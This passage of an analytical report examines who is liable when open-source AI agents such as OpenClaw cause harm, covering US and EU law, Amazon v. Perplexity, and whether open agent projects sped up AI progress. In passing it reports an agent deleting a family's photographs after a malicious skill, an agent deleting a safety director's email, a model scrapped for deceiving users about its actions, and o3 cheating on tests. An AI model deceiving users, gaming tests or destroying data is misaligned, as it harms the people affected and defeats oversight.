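Shapira and colleagues consider it unresolved which people or institutions are responsible for this kind of harm. The family can't sue the agent, which has no legal standing and no money. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of American law that judges often consult, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. A tribunal in British Columbia reached a similar result in 2024. Air Canada had argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own wrong answer about refunds, but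 the tribunal held the airline responsible and awarded the customer a few hundred dollars.

The parent who ran the agent is therefore the most obvious person to sue. In the United States, the family would probably claim negligence, which requires showing that the parent owed them reasonable care, failed to provide it, and so caused a loss that the law compensates. Letting an unsupervised agent delete other people's files looks careless, particularly since OpenClaw's documentation, as quoted by All Things Open, advises owners to treat outside skills as untrusted code and read them before turning them on.

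Well-publicised failures also make later ones easier to foresee. After an agent deleted the email of a safety director at Meta, other owners can hardly argue that such a failure was unforeseeable. Public prototyping may therefore raise the standard of care for everyone who runs an agent later.

In California, the parent also couldn't argue in defence that the agent acted on its own. AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars that defence for anyone who developed, modified or used the AI. The law doesn't itself make anyone liable. The family would still have to prove its case, and the parent could still argue that the loss was unforeseeable, that something else caused it, or that the family should have kept a backup.

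Even if the parent was plainly careless, the family may recover very little in damages. American courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses in negligence cases, and they disagree about whether data counts as property. They also seldom award much for sentimental value, which makes up most of the value of family photographs.

### Whether the people behind the software are liable

OpenClaw's MIT licence provides the code "as is", without any warranty, and excludes the authors' liability for any claim. These terms apply between the authors and the people who use the code. They protect the authors fairly well against an owner who wants compensation for a deleted inbox, although courts don't always enforce such terms, and many refuse to in cases of gross negligence. The family never accepted the licence, so it can't take away any claim they have against the authors.

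The family may have no claim. A court would first have to decide that people who publish free code owe a duty of care to strangers affected by someone else's use of it, and no American court appears to have ruled on that for an agent. The family could argue that the maintainers chose to leave the sandbox off by default, knowing that prompt injection and bad skills were common. The maintainers would reply that they had documented the risk, that the parent gave the agent access to the folder, and that someone else wrote the skill. On these facts the maintainers would probably win, because several people made worse decisions after the maintainers published the code.

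American product liability law can be easier on victims because they don't always have to prove carelessness. But it generally applies to businesses that sell or distribute products, which leaves out most hobbyists, and courts have not settled whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims over the design of Character.AI's chatbot app to go ahead, without deciding who should win. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* describes the future of such claims as uncertain.

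The skill's author is in a weaker position than OpenClaw's maintainers because the author wrote the harmful instruction. If they did so to cause harm, they are liable in principle and may have committed a crime, but the family would first have to find them. If they were only careless, they would raise the same objections as the maintainers about free code and strangers. ClawHub could probably rely on the American law that protects websites from many claims over what users post, although a court might decide otherwise because ClawHub also scans and installs the skills.

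The company that supplies the model has the most money, and it can monitor what its customers' agents do. Its contract is with the parent, so the limits on liability in the company's terms of service don't bind the family. But the family would have to show what the company did wrong. Shapira and colleagues point out that a provider shapes an agent's behaviour through training, while the owner shapes it through instructions, permissions and settings. The company would argue that the model followed the skill exactly, and that it could not know whose photographs were in the folder. This defence would be weaker if the company's tests had shown that the model often deleted files without checking.

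Most of the evidence needed to prove any of this is on the parent's computer. The person behind the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh stayed anonymous and deleted the machines it ran on, so Shambaugh would have had trouble using even a clear law against them. The lawsuits against OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face may produce the first important rulings on agents that harm outsiders. They won't settle how to divide responsibility between a hobbyist, a skill's author and an owner, because OpenAI both built and ran the models.

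### Europe's exemptions for open source

The European Union has gone further in writing rules for these cases. Three of its laws exempt open-source software to some degree.

| Law | What it does | What it exempts | Who is still covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive | Lets people claim compensation for damage from defective products, including software | Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity | Companies that sell software or build open code into their products |
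| AI Act | Sets safety and transparency duties, which regulators enforce | AI systems under free and open-source licences | High-risk systems, banned uses, and systems that have to disclose that they are AI |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Requires makers of digital products to keep them secure | Open-source software that nobody supplies commercially | Manufacturers, with lighter duties for some organisations that support open-source projects |

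EU member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the new Product Liability Directive into national law. It covers products that companies put on the market after that date, so no court has applied it yet. A claimant must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but doesn't have to prove carelessness. If the technology makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, a judge can presume it.

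The directive also deals with lost data more clearly than American law does. It covers the destruction of data that the owner doesn't use for professional purposes, so the family's photographs qualify but a wedding photographer's archive would not. The family could recover mainly the cost of restoring the files. Compensation for their sentimental value depends on each country's law.

OpenClaw's foundation is probably exempt, because the directive's introductory text treats software from non-profit organisations as non-commercial in principle. A lawyer might dispute this by pointing to its closeness to OpenAI and its corporate donors. The skill's author would be exempt if the skill was open source and they had published it as a hobby, but probably not if they had charged for it. The parent isn't a manufacturer, so the family would have to sue them under ordinary national law. A company that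 charges for access to a model is a manufacturer of software under the directive, so the family could sue it if they could show that the model was defective.

The exemption doesn't cover companies that build on free code. Microsoft's Scout uses OpenClaw's technology. If a flaw in the free code made Scout destroy a customer's personal files, the customer could claim against Microsoft but not against the volunteers who wrote the code. This gives companies a financial reason to check open code before they sell it.

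The AI Act gives the family no right to compensation. Its open-source exemption doesn't cover systems that have to disclose that they are AI because they interact directly with people, and an OpenClaw agent that emails the school may be one of these. The amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 would mostly delay the duties for high-risk systems and would not remove the exemption. The Commission also withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to sue over careless use of AI, so those claims still depend on national law.

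The Cyber Resilience Act creates a category, the open-source software steward, for organisations that give sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use. A steward must adopt a written security policy, cooperate with authorities, and report flaws that attackers are exploiting in software it helps to develop, but regulators can't fine it for failing to do so. Most of the Act applies from December 2027, though manufacturers have had to report exploited flaws since September 2026.

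Only legal entities such as companies and foundations can be stewards, which excludes individual programmers. Steinberger may therefore have given OpenClaw new European security duties when he moved it from a personal hobby project to a foundation. The foundation is American, and nobody has yet tested how the rules apply to it.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The most important American ruling on agents so far concerns access to websites. The AI search company Perplexity offers a browser, Comet, whose assistant can log into a customer's Amazon account and shop. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. A district judge ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of Amazon accounts, but the Ninth Circuit appeals court overturned that order on 4 August 2026.

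To win under the federal law, Amazon would have to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 of loss in a year. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains why the claim failed on the first requirement, access. The assistant took screenshots on the customer's computer and sent them to Perplexity's servers, which sent back instructions. Only the customer's computer communicated with Amazon. The judges concluded that the customer had accessed Amazon, using the assistant as a tool.

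The judges also worried that Amazon's theory could make ordinary customers criminals for using an agent, according to McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026). Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that no other federal appeals court had ruled on how the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to agents. The decision covers only the two hacking laws. The judges expressly left open tort claims, such as negligence, and accepted that the result might differ for an agent that had more autonomy or contacted a website from its developer's own servers.

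Digital rights groups welcomed the outcome. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) had supported Perplexity in its *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), joined by Mozilla and the open-source AI group EleutherAI. In its comment on the ruling, EFF agreed that users, not Perplexity, operate the tool. A software trade association backed Amazon's request for a rehearing. According to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026), the association complained that the decision creates "profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator is responsible for it.

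The court refused the rehearing on 10 September, and MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the August ruling stood. Everything-PR's *Ninth Circuit Sides With Perplexity Over Amazon* (2026) reported that by late November the case was back before the district court and had no final judgment.

On 21 September, Amazon filed a new version of its complaint against Perplexity that relies more on contract law (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). It also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. That could matter a good deal if Amazon can prove it, because the ruling depended on how Perplexity's assistant worked. The same weekend, Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's personal agent, and showed Muse users a message saying that access by an unauthorised agent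 broke the conditions they had agreed to.

The appeals court's reasoning fits an open agent running on a home laptop even better than it fits Comet. OpenClaw's developers send it no directions while it works, and only the owner's computer connects to the website. The developers are protected under this reasoning because the owner is treated as the person visiting the site. But the judges noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its customer terms, so an owner who sends OpenClaw to shop on Amazon could be breaking a contract. In practice, Amazon is more likely to block the agent or close the account than to sue the owner.

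The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's post, thought the ruling might push courts to examine how much a software provider helps its users. He compared it with a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against a company whose software helped ticket brokers buy up seats. He expected inconsistent results and expensive defences if providers become responsible once they cross some undefined line. The expense would be harder on a small open-source project than on Amazon or Meta, even if the project won every case.

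This is of little help to the family whose photographs were deleted. The parent had permission to use the shared folder, and the Supreme Court ruled in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that misusing information a person is allowed to access is not hacking.

### Laws for large developers

American lawmakers have mostly focused on the companies that train the strongest models. In 2024, California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have let the state sue developers over serious harm, but the governor vetoed it. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that later state bills moved towards transparency and away from liability, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047.

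California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Both laws use revenue to decide which developers are large, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). New York's threshold is $500 million a year. OpenClaw's foundation doesn't train a frontier model or have revenue close to that. Neither law would give the family a claim against anyone.

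The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, is closer to their case. It would treat AI systems as products and make developers liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care. The bill text from the Senate Judiciary Committee defines a deployer as anyone who uses an AI system, including for personal purposes, so the parent would count as one.

The SAFE AI Act would go further by making model developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). If the Act covered the model behind the parent's agent, the family might have a claim against the model's supplier without having to trace every decision in the scaffold. But the Act is only a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take eighteen months to start. A court would also have to decide whether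 an action is unintended when the model was following a badly written skill.

### Carelessness or publication

People who want stronger liability expect it to make developers careful. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on risks from AI, has written a model bill that would make developers of frontier models liable even if they had not been careless. The institute argues that this would encourage them to make models safe before release. The bill would also void contracts that shift the cost to others. The institute's second model bill would let courts hold developers, distributors and deployers liable together, with each party's share based on its contribution to the harm. Under that bill, a model's developer remains its manufacturer unless somebody alters the model substantially and unforeseeably, and connecting a model to OpenClaw now seems foreseeable.

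Opponents expect liability to slow useful work. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argued that the AI LEAD Act and a second Hawley bill would set back American AI and the economy. Both sides are making predictions with little direct evidence of how liability affects people who publish agents for free.

A made-up example suggests that the effect of liability depends on who has to pay. Suppose an agent has 10,000 users, and each has a one in 100,000 chance per year of causing $20,000 of damage to a stranger. The expected damage is $2,000 a year. A company that charges each user $5 a month earns $600,000 a year, so it can easily cover the damage and may also spend money on reducing it. A hobbyist who charges nothing would have to pay the $2,000 personally. They could spend weeks building a safer default that halves the risk, but many would probably take the code down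 instead and owe nothing for any later version.

If the users are liable instead, each faces an expected cost of 20 cents a year. That is unlikely to make anyone read a skill before installing it, though a $20,000 judgment could ruin the one parent who has to pay it. An employer or insurer that runs or covers thousands of agents has more reason to insist on a sandbox.

The European directive largely follows this logic by exempting hobbyists and holding companies responsible once they sell a product. This seems a better way to discourage carelessness than making volunteers pay, because a company can insure itself, test the code and pass the cost on to its customers. But the exemption treats a project with 300 users the same as one with millions, even though the larger project's defaults affect far more people.

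Under a narrow negligence rule, courts could hold the maintainers of a widely used agent responsible only for leaving out an obvious and easy precaution, such as a sandbox for agents that install strangers' skills. People could still publish rough experiments as long as the defaults were reasonable. But judges would decide after the damage whether a precaution had been obvious, and a maintainer might have to pay a lawyer to prove that a decision was sensible. Maintainers might also stop publishing their threat models and security advisories if opponents could use them in court to show that the maintainers knew about a risk, and others would learn less from their failures.

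Even the European approach works only if the supply chain includes a company. When the parent uses a hosted model, the family can at least try to sue the model's supplier. If the parent runs free code, a free skill and an open-weight model on a home computer, everyone else involved may be exempt or out of reach, and the family can then recover only what the parent can pay.

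## Whether open development has sped up AI progress

If publishing agents brings stronger AI sooner, everyone has less time to prepare for it, which is a broader harm than a few families losing their photographs. OpenClaw has probably brought personal agents to the public sooner, mainly by showing Meta what to build. There is much less evidence that open agent code has improved the underlying models.

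Open projects could speed up the training of better models, the writing of better scaffolds, or the adoption of agents, each without affecting the others. A better scaffold can improve an agent even if its model stays the same, for instance by helping a parent's agent find last month's school letter in its notes. More people can also start using agents even if neither the models nor the scaffolds improve. The effect of open projects in each case is the difference between what happened and what would have happened if nobody had published the code, which GitHub stars don't measure.

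### How publishing an agent could speed things up

Companies can copy a published design and skip much of the trial and error behind it. Eykholt and colleagues note that some commercial agents began as open-source projects. But companies also copy closed products, so public code mostly makes copying faster and more exact. Сизов (2026) recalls in *Мета визнає, що схожість Muse та OpenClaw не є випадковістю* that Meta took the "stories" format from Snapchat, whose code was private.

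A popular free agent also attracts money by proving there is demand. OpenClaw lists press reports from March 2026 about Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu competing to offer one-click installation in China, where district governments were backing new ventures and a cottage industry was selling help with setup. Some of that money may eventually pay for stronger models. In the short run, though, running agents competes with training for the same chips. Anthropic cited limited capacity when it stopped letting OpenClaw owners use their flat-rate subscriptions.

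Open scaffolds can improve models most directly by producing recordings of agents at work, which developers can use as training data. Pan and colleagues did this in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024). They collected 2,438 programming tasks that could be marked automatically, and used OpenHands, an open agent, to record closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic solving some of them. They then trained an open-weight Qwen model on 491 successful recordings. Its score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from GitHub, rose from 7 per cent to about 21 per cent.

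The Qwen model improved by imitating stronger models, so its gains helped a follower catch up but did not advance the best models. The leading companies can write their own scaffolds and pay for their own practice tasks. They may still have saved time by using public ones, but they publish too little about their training for outsiders to tell how much.

### OpenClaw's influence on Meta

Meta has been unusually frank about what it took from OpenClaw. Nat Friedman, head of product at Meta Superintelligence Labs, started using the agent in January 2026 and bought several hundred Mac minis, small desktop computers popular with OpenClaw owners, so his colleagues could run it too, according to 华尔街见闻's *上线12天跑赢ChatGPT，Meta爆款AI自曝老底，灵魂文件来自OpenClaw*. At the end of April, Mark Zuckerberg told investors that OpenClaw offered "a very exciting glimpse" of what agents could do but that setting it up was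 "pretty rough", The New Claw Times reported.

News of Meta's own version came out soon afterwards. Gizmodo's *Meta Reportedly Building OpenClaw-Like Agent Called ‘Hatch’* relays a report that Meta wanted a consumer version, partly because OpenClaw was too complicated for most people. According to The New Claw Times, Meta aimed to finish internal testing by the end of June. Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, on 8 September.

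Two weeks later, a software developer asked Muse to compare its own system files with OpenClaw's public code. Muse reported that some files had the same names, including SOUL.md and MEMORY.md, and that the main sentences of its SOUL.md matched OpenClaw's template almost word for word. An agent's description of itself is poor evidence, but other users reported the same thing and Friedman did not deny it. He said that his team had built Muse from scratch and that OpenClaw had "heavily inspired" it. When asked about the matching files, he replied that Steinberger "got those things exactly right", according to ClawBeat's *Meta admits Muse's likeness to OpenClaw isn't a coincidence* (2026).

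So Meta copied at least part of the design. Outsiders can't check whether it also copied code, which OpenClaw's licence would have allowed.

It is harder to say how much sooner Muse arrived as a result. In July 2025, four months before Steinberger started his project, Zuckerberg published a letter promising "personal superintelligence" for everyone. In December 2025, when OpenClaw was still obscure, Meta agreed to buy Manus, which made a general-purpose agent. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes Muse as long in development. Meta would very probably have launched some personal agent anyway.

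A handful of text files can't have saved Meta's engineers much time. Knowing that people wanted an agent they could message like a friend, and would trust it with their accounts, probably helped more. Meta still had to build the parts OpenClaw lacked, including a virtual machine in Meta's cloud for each Muse agent and a separate system, called Sentinel, that decides whether to allow an action, block it or ask the user. A reasonable guess is that OpenClaw brought Muse forward by a few months, but no published evidence rules out a few weeks or a year.

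Much of Muse's spread was due to Meta's size. ClawBeat's *Meta's AI agent Muse draws 500,000 users in a week* (2026) reports that about half of these first-week users used it daily. 华尔街见闻 reports about 2.8 million installations in the first twelve days, and cites an estimate that more than 95 per cent of the early users also used Facebook. Muse was free to try and needed no technical skill, whereas OpenClaw's difficulty had kept people without technical skills away. OpenClaw's largest effect on adoption may therefore have come through a competitor's product.

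### OpenAI and Dots

OpenAI hired Steinberger himself. When the company announced the hire on 15 February, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that Steinberger was joining "to drive the next generation of personal agents" (Fortune, 2026). Zuckerberg had also approached him, according to Roytburg. Padmanabhan noted that OpenAI did not give Steinberger's exact role or say whether new products would follow (*OpenAI ropes in OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger to lead personal agent push*, 2026).

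Seven months later, on 29 September, OpenAI launched Dots, personal agents that keep working in the background and contact their owners when they need something. OpenAI was working on agents long before it hired Steinberger, so the launch can't simply be credited to him. It released Operator, which used a web browser for its customers, in January 2025, and ChatGPT agent, which had its own virtual computer, that July. Three days before the Dots launch, Reece (2026) argued in *Muse's mission* that OpenAI had shipped all the pieces of a product like Muse months earlier but had failed to put them together or market them well.

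In Fried's account of the launch, *Meet OpenAI's "dots"* (2026), Altman did not credit OpenClaw and said the inspiration came from the AI assistants in films. Dot's design also differs from OpenClaw's more than Muse's does. A Dot hands jobs to other OpenAI agents and relies heavily on connections to services such as email and Slack, while OpenClaw relies more on text files for personality and memory, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI DevDay 2026* (2026).

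OpenClaw may have influenced Dots indirectly, through Meta. Fried presents Dots as OpenAI's answer to Meta's Muse. Three weeks is too short to build such a product, but OpenAI could have changed the launch date in that time. OpenAI first offered Dots only to paying customers, although Altman told reporters to expect a version for billions of people someday.

The model may have held OpenAI back more than the scaffold did. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) reports that OpenAI had just scrapped a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had done. OpenAI launched Dots on the older GPT-6 Astra, and no published scaffold could have fixed the newer model's deception.

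Microsoft's link to OpenClaw is easier to establish. According to The Verge, a Microsoft vice president confirmed to The Information in the spring that the company was exploring technologies like OpenClaw for businesses. Microsoft's workplace assistant, Scout, then used OpenClaw's technology directly.

People close to OpenClaw tend to see it as the forerunner of these products. Steinberger told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he had nearly deleted the project from exhaustion, and described his attitude at the time as "I did show you the future, you build it." In November, The New Stack interviewed Vincent Koc, an early maintainer who is now the foundation's chief architect, and in its headline credited the project with "being Meta's muse" (reproduced in ClawBeat's *OpenClaw at one*, 2026). Friedman's statements are better evidence, since Meta gains little by admitting that it borrowed a design.

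### What a scaffold adds to the same model

Researchers measure what a scaffold contributes by running the same model on the same tasks with different scaffolds. Early tests found large differences. OpenAI noted in August 2024 that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 GitHub bug reports, ranged from 2.7 per cent with an early scaffold to 28.3 per cent with a later one.

A Princeton team had shown one reason for this a few months earlier. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues built *SWE-agent* (2024), an open scaffold with commands designed for a language model. For instance, the model could view a file in short sections, and the scaffold rejected edits that introduced syntax errors. GPT-4 Turbo solved 18 per cent of the same 300 problems with these commands and 11 per cent with an ordinary command line.

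In 2025, members of the same team tested whether models still needed this help. Their *mini-SWE-agent* has a core of about 100 lines and gives the model only a command line. On SWE-bench Verified, it scored about 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4 and 74 per cent with Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic reported 73 and 81 per cent for the same models with its own scaffold. Other settings, such as limits on the length of each model's reasoning, may explain some of the gap.

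GPT-4o scored about 22 per cent with the same tiny scaffold. Switching to Opus 4.5 therefore added more than 50 points, compared with at most 8 from switching to Anthropic's scaffold. Some of the public problems may have appeared in newer models' training data, which would exaggerate the difference between models. But the difference is still large enough to suggest that models can now do much of what SWE-agent's special commands did for GPT-4.

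Another Princeton project found a case where the scaffold made a very large difference. For the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs, covering nine models and nine sets of tasks, to compare models and scaffolds separately. In one of the task sets, CORE-Bench Hard, an agent gets the code behind a scientific paper and has to reproduce the results. Kapoor's follow-up post, *CORE-Bench is solved* (December 2025), compared the team's own scaffold for this test, CORE-Agent, with Anthropic's Claude Code.

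| Model | Score with CORE-Agent | Score with Claude Code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% | −9 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% | +14 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% | +18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% | +36 points |

The test has only 45 tasks, so a difference of 9 points is four tasks and could easily be chance. A difference of 36 points is sixteen tasks, which is much less likely to be chance. When Kapoor checked Opus 4.5's answers by hand, he found that the automatic marking had rejected some correct ones, and the model's score with Claude Code rose to 95 per cent.

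Anyone who tested these models only with CORE-Agent would have concluded that Opus 4.5 was worse than Opus 4.1. This is a small agent overhang, since the newer model could already do the work but the scaffold concealed it. In this case, however, the open scaffold held the model back, and a company closed the gap with a proprietary product, Claude Code.

METR, the research group that found o3 cheating, reached a different result in *Measuring Time Horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026). A model's time horizon is how long a human expert would need for the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR compared its own fairly simple scaffolds with Claude Code, running Opus 4.5, and with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, running GPT-5. Neither product did significantly better than METR's scaffolds. When METR repeatedly resampled the results to allow for chance, Claude Code did better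 in about half the samples, and Codex did better in only about one in seven.

These findings are consistent if a poorly suited scaffold can waste much of a model's ability, while improving a decent one further adds little. METR maintains its scaffolds for testing new models, whereas Kapoor's team had designed CORE-Agent for earlier models. If this explanation is right, better public scaffolds would mostly help people who would otherwise use a bad one, such as hobbyists and small companies.

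All of these tests use programming or research tasks with a clear end. None measures what OpenClaw added for ordinary owners, such as phone messaging, heartbeats and memory that lasts for months. An agent that notices an email from a child's school may be far more useful than one that waits for a question, yet both would get the same score for fixing a bug.

A more informative experiment would give the same 500 everyday tasks to four agents: AutoGPT's original scaffold and OpenClaw, each paired once with GPT-4 and once with a current model. If AutoGPT nearly matched OpenClaw when both used the current model, three years of work on open scaffolds would have contributed little to performance on these tasks. If only OpenClaw with the current model did well, the improvement would have needed both the newer scaffold and the newer model.

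### Ideas that several people have at once

Christiano doubted in 2023 that any one agent project mattered much to the speed of progress. His example was chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. Several people discovered it independently within two months of GPT-3's release in 2020, and OpenAI staff had discussed it before training the model. It did not spread widely at first because few people had access to GPT-3 and it did not yet work very well. He thought tools like AutoGPT had a similar history, and had become popular before they were very useful.

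The history of agents supports him. Yao and colleagues' *ReAct* described a loop of reasoning and tool use in October 2022, and AutoGPT and BabyAGI appeared within days of each other the following spring. Binns made a related argument in February that OpenClaw felt new but wasn't.

If several teams are close to the same idea, stopping one of them delays it only until the next team gets there. Suppose that *k* teams would each have the idea at a random time during the same year. The average gap between the first team and the second is

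12 / (*k* + 1) months

The gap is four months with two teams and one month with eleven. Christiano's argument therefore implies that a single project has a small but nonzero effect. The formula also assumes that the second team would publish its version and that people would notice. AutoGPT's many imitators show that the basic idea was easy to come up with, but nobody else turned it into something as popular as OpenClaw in the two and a half years after AutoGPT.

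Sceptics also argue that better models and more computing power explain most of the progress. Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), attributed 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement in language models to greater scale and the rest to better methods. Their data end in 2023 and measure how well models predict text, so they are weak evidence about agents. But OpenClaw's timing also supports the sceptics' argument, because public scaffolds existed for years before models were good enough to make one popular.

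UN University Campus Computing Centre's *The Lobster in the Machine* takes nearly the opposite view. It treats agents as a new wave of AI defined by the ability to act rather than by smarter models. That describes what changed for users reasonably well, but it doesn't explain the cause well, because AutoGPT had the same ability to act and still got stuck in loops.

A better reply to the sceptics is that a good technique can improve a model as much as a large increase in computing power. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson and colleagues reviewed ways of improving a finished model, including scaffolds. They estimated that most of these techniques raised scores on relevant tests at least as much as a fivefold increase in training computation would. Epoch AI has estimated that the computation used to train leading models grows four-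 to fivefold a year, so such a technique could match about a year of growth. But the gain comes only once, and it shrinks if the next model no longer needs the technique. The results with mini-SWE-agent suggest that later models no longer needed some of SWE-agent's commands.

### The lag of open-weight models

Open-weight models give hobbyists and small companies more to work with, but these models still trail the best closed ones. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated an average lag of about three months on a combined index of test scores. Chinese companies make most of the strongest open-weight models, and in January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The two estimates cover different models and periods, but both rely on public tests, which may make the lag look shorter than it is in everyday work.

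OpenClaw may have helped to narrow the gap with the frontier. Fortune reported in March 2026 that the OpenClaw craze had pushed China's open-source model builders forward, according to OpenClaw's summary of the article. More customers and attention would plausibly do that, but there is no estimate of how many months the builders gained. Even a gain of several months would mean faster progress among the followers, not at the frontier.

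### How much faster

Open agent projects have probably had little effect on how capable the best models are. They contributed tests, tools and some training data, but the leading companies had the money and the motive to make their own. This judgement would change if one of those companies disclosed that it had trained a leading model largely on public agent tasks, or had bought much more computing power because of demand from agents like OpenClaw. Comparing two models that differ only in whether they were trained on the public material would provide stronger evidence than either disclosure.

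In 2024, open work substantially improved what agents could do with the same model. Scaffolds like SWE-agent made GPT-4 perform far better than a plain command line did. The benefit now looks smaller for skilled teams and is largely unmeasured for everyone else. The case that open development has sped up progress would be much stronger if OpenClaw clearly beat a simple loop on months of everyday work with a current model. It would be weaker if companies' private scaffolds already had the same features before anyone published them.

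The evidence is strongest for OpenClaw's effect on adoption, because Friedman has said what his team took from it. Falling prices and Meta's enormous audience also mattered, and Meta and OpenAI were both already planning agents, so OpenClaw more plausibly sped up adoption by a few months than by several years. Meta could largely settle the question by releasing its plans from before January 2026. If they already described an agent in a chat app with a similar launch date, OpenClaw contributed little beyond some file names. If they described a different product, or one due in 2027, OpenClaw led Meta to bring personal agents to millions of people much sooner than it otherwise would have.
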